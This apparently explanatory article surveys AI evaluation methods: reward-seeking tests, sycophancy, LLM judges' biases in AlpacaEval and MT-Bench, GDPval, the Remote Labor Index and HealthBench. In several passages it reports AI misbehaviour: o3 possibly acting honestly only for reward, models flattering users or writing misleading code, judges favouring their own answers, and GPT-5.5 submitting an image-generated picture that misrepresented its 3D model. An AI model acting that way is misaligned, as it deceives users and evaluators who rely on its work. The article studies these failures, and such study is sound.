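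Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, which gave them a ground truth. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests its results suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. If they are right about o3, a good score on an honesty test is less reassuring than it looks, because a model may behave honestly only when it expects honesty to earn a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the work, recommends checking for this during training as well as after release.

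### The case for user feedback, and what might protect it

Despite these problems, users' preferences remain the most direct evidence of whether a model is useful to them. A user is usually the best judge of whether an explanation was clear or a letter sounded right, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals the company was watching when it recognised the problem with the April update. Users are less reliable judges when errors are hard to spot or good advice is unwelcome.

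Researchers have tested several safeguards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, but this kind of training requires an answer key. The team also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity, but did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Cheng and colleagues found that neither using a neutral tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI reduced the effect of flattery on their judgement.

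Another option is to have someone other than the user rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this would reduce sycophancy, because a user who holds a mistaken belief is likely to reward answers that agree with it, but they have not tested this.

The most promising results come from penalising agreement directly. In 2024 Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from each answer's reward, then choosing the answer with the highest remaining reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, but they have not yet tried it in training. Their penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers would first have to know which beliefs are false.

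## Models as judges in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model, rather than a person, picks the better of two answers. Researchers released it in 2023 as a quick way to test chatbots during development, because collecting thousands of human votes after every change would have taken too long. The models behind its scores are now out of date, but many later tests use the same method.

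Every model answers the same 805 instructions, which resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, in random order. The tested model's win rate is the percentage of instructions on which the judge prefers its answer. The original version used GPT-4 as the judge and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the baseline. GPT-4's own win rate was 95.3 percent, which left little room for better models to score higher. The second version used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. It also replaced whole wins and losses with the judge's probability of preferring the tested model's answer, so a narrow preference might add only 0.55 of a win.

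According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the original judge made 1,000 comparisons in 24 minutes for $13.60, while crowd workers took about ten hours and cost $300. The developers also collected four human votes on each of about 650 instructions. The judge agreed with the majority of human voters 69.2 percent of the time, while a single person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7 percent of the time. A model can agree with the majority more often than a person does because people differ a good deal from one another and the judge is more consistent. The judge's 69.2 percent is less impressive given that a program that always picked the longer answer reached 62.2 percent.

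### Agreement with people on MT-Bench

Researchers came to accept models as judges largely because of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers.

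With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge on the first part of each question 85 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. GPT-4 therefore predicted which answer a graduate student would prefer about as well as another graduate student did, but these figures don't show whether the preferred answer was correct.

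The averages also depend on which models were compared. GPT-4 agreed with people around 70 percent of the time when two models were about equally good, and almost 100 percent of the time when one was far better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, so many of the comparisons were easy, whereas comparisons between today's leading models are mostly close.

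### Position, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also measured the judges' biases. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of similar quality, then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65 percent of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30 percent. Anthropic's Claude v1 favoured the first answer for 75 percent.

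Some newer judges also have position bias, but not always in the same direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, the same model mostly preferred the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders only once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias. Because the bias can change with the task, researchers can't measure it once for each judge and subtract it everywhere. AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the answers, so the bias roughly cancels out over many instructions. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule and counted an answer as the winner only if the judge preferred it in both orders.

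Judges can also change their verdicts when rerun under the same conditions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on the same pairs, and their verdicts flipped in about 3 to 8 percent of runs.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time. But GPT-4 still tended to prefer longer answers. On AlpacaEval's test data, when the lengths clearly differed, the original judge chose the longer answer 68 percent of the time, and people did so 64 percent of the time.

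Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they are better. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to say whether this was bias. Later studies used cases where the judge's own answer was known to be worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, showed that this can also mislead, because a judge that can't solve a problem may guess and pick a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. They compared how often a judge chose its own bad answer with how often it chose an equally bad answer from another model. On AlpacaEval data, Llama 3.1 8B had a 39.1 percent chance of choosing its own worse answer, only 6.8 points higher than its chance of choosing another model's. When the researchers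 repeated four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90 percent of the apparent self-preference. Some bias remained, including 22.9 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

Much newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Telling them which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned something false about a drug will repeat the error in its answer and then judge it correct, even if it doesn't recognise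 its own writing.

Choosing a different judge from the same company may not solve the problem, because earlier studies described in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models from their own family. The bias matters less when the models differ widely in quality. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order.

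### Controlling for length

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people showed a preference for long answers similar to the judge model's. But once the benchmark had a public ranking, model developers could gain a lot from making their models wordier. Dubois and colleagues used a regression to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

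For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression predicts the judge's preference as

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The θ term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The function tanh flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from being longer still. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect each model differently.

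A program first estimates the difficulty of every instruction from all models' results. It then fits the other terms for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. To compute a model's score, it sets the length term to zero, calculates the probability of a win on each of the 805 instructions, and averages those probabilities. Suppose that on one instruction the length term is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.2. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the model's answer is logistic(0.4), or 60 percent. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.2), or 45 percent, so the model's lead on that instruction came entirely from length.

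Chatbot Arena's style control, introduced later the same year, uses much the same idea. To see how well the correction worked, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Win rate, concise | Win rate, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
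| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between scores under the two instructions shrank from 41 points to 10. For the older GPT-4, it shrank only from 14 to 12, either because the regression missed some of the bias or because the detailed answers really were better.

Across 38 models, the length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters also like long answers, so a close match between the two rankings can't show that either measures only quality. The corrected score could still be manipulated.

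Removing the effect of length can also make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length helped when length had little to do with quality and hurt when longer answers were better. On one dataset where longer answers were better, the method found 58 percent of the two best answers without the correction and 52 percent with it. However, the "true" ranking for that dataset came from GPT-4, which may have favored detailed answers as the judge did.

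### How a judge's errors change a ranking

Suppose model A truly beats the baseline in 60 of 100 comparisons, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time whichever answer is better. The judge recognises 48 of A's 60 wins and wrongly counts 8 of its 40 losses as wins, which gives A 56 wins. Model B, which truly wins 55, gets 53. The gap shrinks from five points to three, but with enough comparisons, a judge with random errors still ranks the models in the right order.

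The order can change if the errors favour one model. In the last row of this table, the judge is still right about 80 of B's 100 comparisons, but most of its errors are in B's favour:

| Model and type of error | True wins | Losses counted as wins | Wins counted as losses | Judged wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, random errors | 60 | 8 | 12 | 56 |
| B, random errors | 55 | 9 | 11 | 53 |
| B, favourable errors | 55 | 15 | 5 | 65 |

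B now leads by nine points, although the judge is equally accurate for both models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a judge that agrees with the truth 80 percent of the time can put a model's score up to 20 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two models whose true scores are almost 40 points apart. To guarantee the right order for models two points apart, the judge would have to agree with the truth more than 99 percent of the time.

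Errors in real tests can be just as one-sided. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with access to the official answers agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It wrongly rejected 10.8 percent of the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9 percent, so it marked 62 percent correct, compared with 72 percent for the human raters.

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU. Llama was right on 79 percent of the questions, but the resulting order of the top ten models was far from correct.

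### Why a judge can at best halve the expert work

Researchers can correct these errors by having experts mark some of the same answers. Suppose the judge gives a model a win rate of 56 percent over 10,000 comparisons. Experts mark 200 others, and on those their win rate for the model is four points higher than the judge's. Adding the four points gives an estimate of 60 percent:

estimate = average judge score + average of (expert score − judge score)

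This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right result on average. But the correction depends on only 200 expert marks, and more verdicts from the judge don't reduce its random error.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much expert work the best method of this kind can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, n expert marks plus unlimited judge verdicts are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) expert marks alone. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's marks are correct no more often than the answers it marks, so such a judge can at most halve the number of expert marks needed.

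For example, a judge might correctly mark 90 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones. If the model being judged is right half the time, 100 expert marks combined with this judge are worth up to 278 expert marks alone. That falls to at most 164 for a model that is right 90 percent of the time, and 134 at 95 percent. Good models make few mistakes, so the judge's own errors make up a larger share of its rejections. Out of 100 answers from the model that is right 90 percent of the time, the judge rejects nine of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes.

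The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, and that researchers choose at random which answers the experts mark. It covers only methods that are right on average for every model and don't use knowledge of which questions the judge handles well. Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the correction method described above. The limit doesn't hold when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be more accurate than the model it marks.

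In pairwise tests like AlpacaEval, a model's score is its win rate, which may be close to 50 percent even for an excellent model if its opponents are strong. A judge can easily be right more often than that, and then the proof doesn't apply. The savings may still be small. In the example where the true win rate is 60 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time, 100 expert marks are worth at most 154. When GPT-4 judged models on MT-Bench, the measured limit was always below two. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B and, slightly, in another case when probabilities were used.

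The result matters most for the newest models because there may be no better model to judge them, and their scores often differ by only a few points. It also applies to crowd workers, who can't save more than half of the expert work if they are less accurate than the system they rate, as may have happened in machine translation.

### Hard questions, with and without an answer key

Model judges are least reliable on questions they can't answer themselves. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a GPT-4o judge chose correctly in only 57 percent of difficult pairs of answers for which the correct choice was known, even though it wrote its own answer before comparing the pair.

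Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a reference answer helps. Analysts with finance degrees marked 1,200 answers to questions in business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. Judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which exactly one was correct. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts as a kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect):

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
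|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its own reference answers didn't help, while references written by people nearly closed the gap with the easier questions. The correctness of the reference mattered most. GPT-4o answers that people had checked and found correct worked about as well as references written by people. A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. When judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with references written by people, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own.

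MT-Bench used GPT-4's answers as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Zheng and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 such a reference when it marked mathematics answers reduced its failures from 14 to 3 out of 20 in a small test. But Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

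A judge can give a wrong mark even when the reference answer is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. This helps when the reference is wrong, but a judge that has learned something false may also ignore a correct reference. For long pieces of writing, a single reference may not be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's marks for written judgments from a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of human examiners.

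### How developers use judges now

Developers now use model judges not only for rankings but also to provide rewards during training and to filter the artificial data that models learn from, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). The survey also describes newer judges that carry out checks before reaching a verdict, instead of only reading the answers. Other judges apply written marking schemes, as in the medical benchmark HealthBench, or compare professional work, as GDPval's automated grader does.

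*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, combines several safeguards. Three judges from different developers mark each essay using the case and a reference solution, and the essay gets the median score. *GPBam* also has the judges mark the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If the last two scored well, the judges would not be marking legal reasoning.

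Taking the median protects against one unusually harsh or generous judge, but not against errors that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a cheaper, specialised grader had made on HealthBench. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the 27.5 percent expected if their errors were independent.

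*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems either treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or make rough corrections, such as asking the judge several times. It proposes calculating a model's score in a way that accounts for how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Researchers need some answers with known marks to estimate those rates, and for the hardest tasks experts usually have to supply the marks.

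## Experts comparing work products in GDPval

GDPval is a benchmark of paid office work. Its name refers to gross domestic product, which guided the choice of occupations. OpenAI introduced it on September 25, 2025, in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*. The company paid experts from the relevant occupation to compare a model's work, such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design drawing, with a professional's.

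### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. They took the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to five per sector. To identify these, they had GPT-4o classify each occupation's tasks, as listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks given more weight. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The occupations include lawyers, software developers, concierges, private detectives and registered nurses, though nurses are included only for their work at a computer.

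The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. They based the tasks on their own past work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished product the expert made. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the published results come from these 220. Half of the 220 take a professional five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

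This sample was chosen more carefully than those in most benchmarks, but it is still small. The 220 tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the team counted, or 14 percent.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose work by its share of GDP, because they expect AI revenue to come mostly from a few fields where the best models pay off. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. Its best score in November 2026 was 12 percent. This selection makes sense for an investor who wants to know which fields will produce the most AI revenue, but it is less useful for someone who wants to know how AI will affect workers such as order clerks.

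### How experts compared the deliverables

Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries* (2025) lists an investment banker's competitor landscape, an overview of the rival companies in a market, as one of the deliverables. For a task like this, one professional writes the request and produces the human version. A model produces its own version from the same request and files, but cannot ask questions. Another professional from the same occupation then sees the request, the files and the unlabeled versions, ranks the versions and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

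Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess which version came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

### Results since the launch

When GDPval launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and graders rated 47.6 percent of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. Scores for OpenAI's models had risen from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to about 39 percent for GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI was reporting 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking by December 2025 and described it as the first model to match or beat human experts on well-specified tasks.

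OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. GPT-6.2 Astra launched on November 17, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Nobody can combine this gain with the earlier GDPval scores to track progress over time, because the tasks are different, and outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI keeps it private.

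### How much a difference in win rate can mean

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how well the experts agreed by giving each verdict a number H: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders on one deliverable is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a win and a loss give 0, and a win and a tie give 0.5. The average was 70.8 percent. Two graders who ignored the work and picked a side at random would reach 50 percent, so the experts were only about 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

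Random graders would also give every model a win rate of 50 percent, which looks like parity with professionals. The dispute over Microsoft's translation system raised the same problem. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each grader picks it 82 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two graders then agree on about 70 percent of comparisons, close to the real figure. A model whose work is truly better on 30 tasks out of 100 would win 37 of them, and one that is better on 80 would win 69. Random errors shrink the gap, as they do with a model judge, and make the weaker model look better. But they can't lift a model above 50 percent, so a score of 70.9 percent must reflect a real preference among graders.

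A model's score also depends on which 220 tasks are in the set. Verdicts on the same task tend to agree, so the 1,980 comparisons carry less information than 1,980 independent ones would. A rough calculation from the agreement figure gives a 95 percent margin of error of plus or minus 3 to 5 points for a single model. Claude's nine-point lead over GPT-5 at launch was therefore probably real, but a gap of four or five points might have disappeared with a different set of tasks.

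OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time, five points less than they agreed with each other. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin. It did worse on the work of strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't mark them reliably, for example when it would have needed the internet. They don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

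### What the win rate leaves out

Claude's 47.6 percent includes ties as well as wins. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called a tie 10 percent of the time, each would win 45 percent of the comparisons and score 55 percent. Parity is therefore somewhat above 50 percent, and Claude was more than 2.4 points short of it.

A loss also counts the same however bad the work is. The team had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to find out how bad they were. About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26 percent were for work that was unfit for use but not dangerous. Just under half were for acceptable work that was weaker than the professional's, and in 23 percent the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons,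 so roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables would have been catastrophic. For a company using the model for thousands of documents, that rate would matter at least as much as the win rate.

Because of such errors, someone has to check the work, and checking takes time. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professional. But if the professional reviews its attempt and does the task from scratch whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is

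model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

where w is the model's win rate. For GPT-5 this comes to 4 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes, so the professional finishes only 1.12 times faster than without the model. With GPT-4o the same procedure is slower than working alone. These estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Appearance affected the results considerably. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and Claude on looks, such as the layout of slides. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude's win rate as 14 percent on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22 percent, and 45 to 48 percent on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so formatting may not explain all of that gap. Better evidence comes from an experiment with GPT-5, which had left stray black squares in more than half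 of its PDFs. When the team told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. That gain is valid if the test is meant to measure how useful the finished document is to a client, but not if it is meant to measure skill at law or accounting, which the fix didn't improve.

The models also had unusually clear instructions. In another experiment, the team cut the requests to 42 percent of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Patwardhan and colleagues list the clear instructions as a limitation, since professionals often have to find out what the task is before they can start. They also acknowledge that 30 tasks is a small number for a whole occupation,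 and that the benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, a month after GDPval appeared, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released another test of paid work, with very different results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, together worth about $144,000. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work, paying an average of $41 for a sample of a past job. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. Half of the projects had taken 11.5 hours or more. The researchers published only ten of the projects, to prevent contamination.

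The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows some projects with the models' attempts. In one, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photographs and measurements. The freelancer had to draw a clean plan with dimensions, suggest furniture layouts, and make realistic images of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the picture didn't match it. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but the Center still judged that its work would not have been accepted.

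Evaluators review the brief, the input files, and the model's and freelancer's deliverables, then give the model's work one of three verdicts. The lowest means the work satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it. The middle verdict means the work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and a client would accept it. The highest means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive either of the top two verdicts. Before using this method, the researchers tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could meet every listed criterion and still look unprofessional.

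When Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) launched, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, equivalent to six of 240 projects. RLI reports that 45.6 percent of failed projects had poor-quality work, 35.7 percent were incomplete, and 17.6 percent had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. These categories can overlap.

Scale AI also reports that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, with a majority of three deciding the final verdict. This rate can't be compared directly with GDPval's 71 percent, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time. The high rate therefore shows that evaluators agreed most of the work was unacceptable, but it is weak evidence that they would pick out the same few successes.

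The highest score so far is Fable 5's 15.8 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 percent. All three scores came within about eight months of the launch, and Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with newer versions. Some of the improvement probably comes from better tools. The agents tested at launch could spend at most $30 on each project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The Center for AI Safety made these changes to find out what the models can do with good tools, but they make the scores a worse measure of how much the models themselves improved.

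The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with a model judge. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3 percent, then used it on two new models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 percent. It still ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, so it remained useful for comparing them.

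### Why the results were so different

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in about 39 percent of comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index. One possible explanation is that GDPval graders only have to say which version is better, so a model can win with work that no client would pay for, as long as the human version is worse.

But the follow-up ratings of GPT-5's losses suggest that asking about acceptability would have raised its GDPval score. The experts considered about 71 percent of the losing deliverables acceptable or even better than the professional's. If everything that won or tied was also usable, about 82 percent of GPT-5's work was usable, more than twice the share that was at least as good as the professional's. The choice of question matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain the gap, because asking about acceptability would probably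 have widened it.

The Remote Labor Index has a stricter standard than "usable", because the work must also satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did. GPT-5 met a similar standard in the 39 percent of GDPval comparisons that it won or tied. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also know which version is the professional's, and might look harder for faults in the other one. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-5's results on the two benchmarks, because it would have to turn more than nine in ten of the model's wins and ties into rejections.

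Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the tasks. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, architecture, animation or video, which require an agent to operate specialised software. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering work that many professions share, such as writing and web search. The early successes on their own index included report writing, data retrieval, and some audio and image work. A truncated video or an empty file would lose whichever of the two questions was asked.

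Task length seems to matter less. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index the newer models did no worse on projects that had taken people more time. A model that writes hours' worth of code in minutes can still fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly.

Work at Epoch AI shows more clearly how the choice of question affects the result, because the tasks were of the same kind each time. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65 percent of the rubric's points. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the successors to those two, met the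 standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A high score on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that a model could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the two tests to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. GDPval's tasks and the Index's freelance projects both exclude work that requires talking with the client, so neither test covers cases where the client changes the brief halfway through.

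## Physicians' marking schemes in HealthBench

GDPval's graders compare whole pieces of work and can weigh their qualities however they like. With a rubric, experts decide beforehand what a good answer should contain, and graders then answer a series of yes-or-no questions. OpenAI used this method for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that it released in May 2025.

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and in each one the model must answer the last message from a patient, another member of the public or a health professional. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language model generated most of the conversations, and OpenAI filtered them for realism. Physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. According to HLTH (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total.

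Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer gains points for doing something it should, such as asking about a missing symptom, and loses points for an error or a dangerous omission.

### Marking one answer

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the model judge. It gets the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. The score is then

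score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example with a short rubric. A doctor writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed. The patient has received clotting factor, but the swelling is getting worse and the blood pressure is still falling. The model's answer recommends fluids and more clotting factor:

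| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the doctor to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to tell the doctor to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer gets −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the doctor to call the intensive care team, it would have earned 17 points, or 0.68. That sentence is worth 20 points because the rubric both adds points for including it and deducts points for leaving it out. Other physicians might have chosen different weights, and *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one item counts for more than another.

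A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, with a minimum of zero. Ravichandran and colleagues also raise each negative conversation score to zero before averaging, while *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) follows OpenAI's paper and applies the minimum only to the average. If a model scored −0.12 on one conversation and 0.60 on another, the first method would give it 0.30 and the second 0.24. Scores from different teams may therefore not be comparable, especially on hard questions, where more answers score below zero.

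### Scores since the launch

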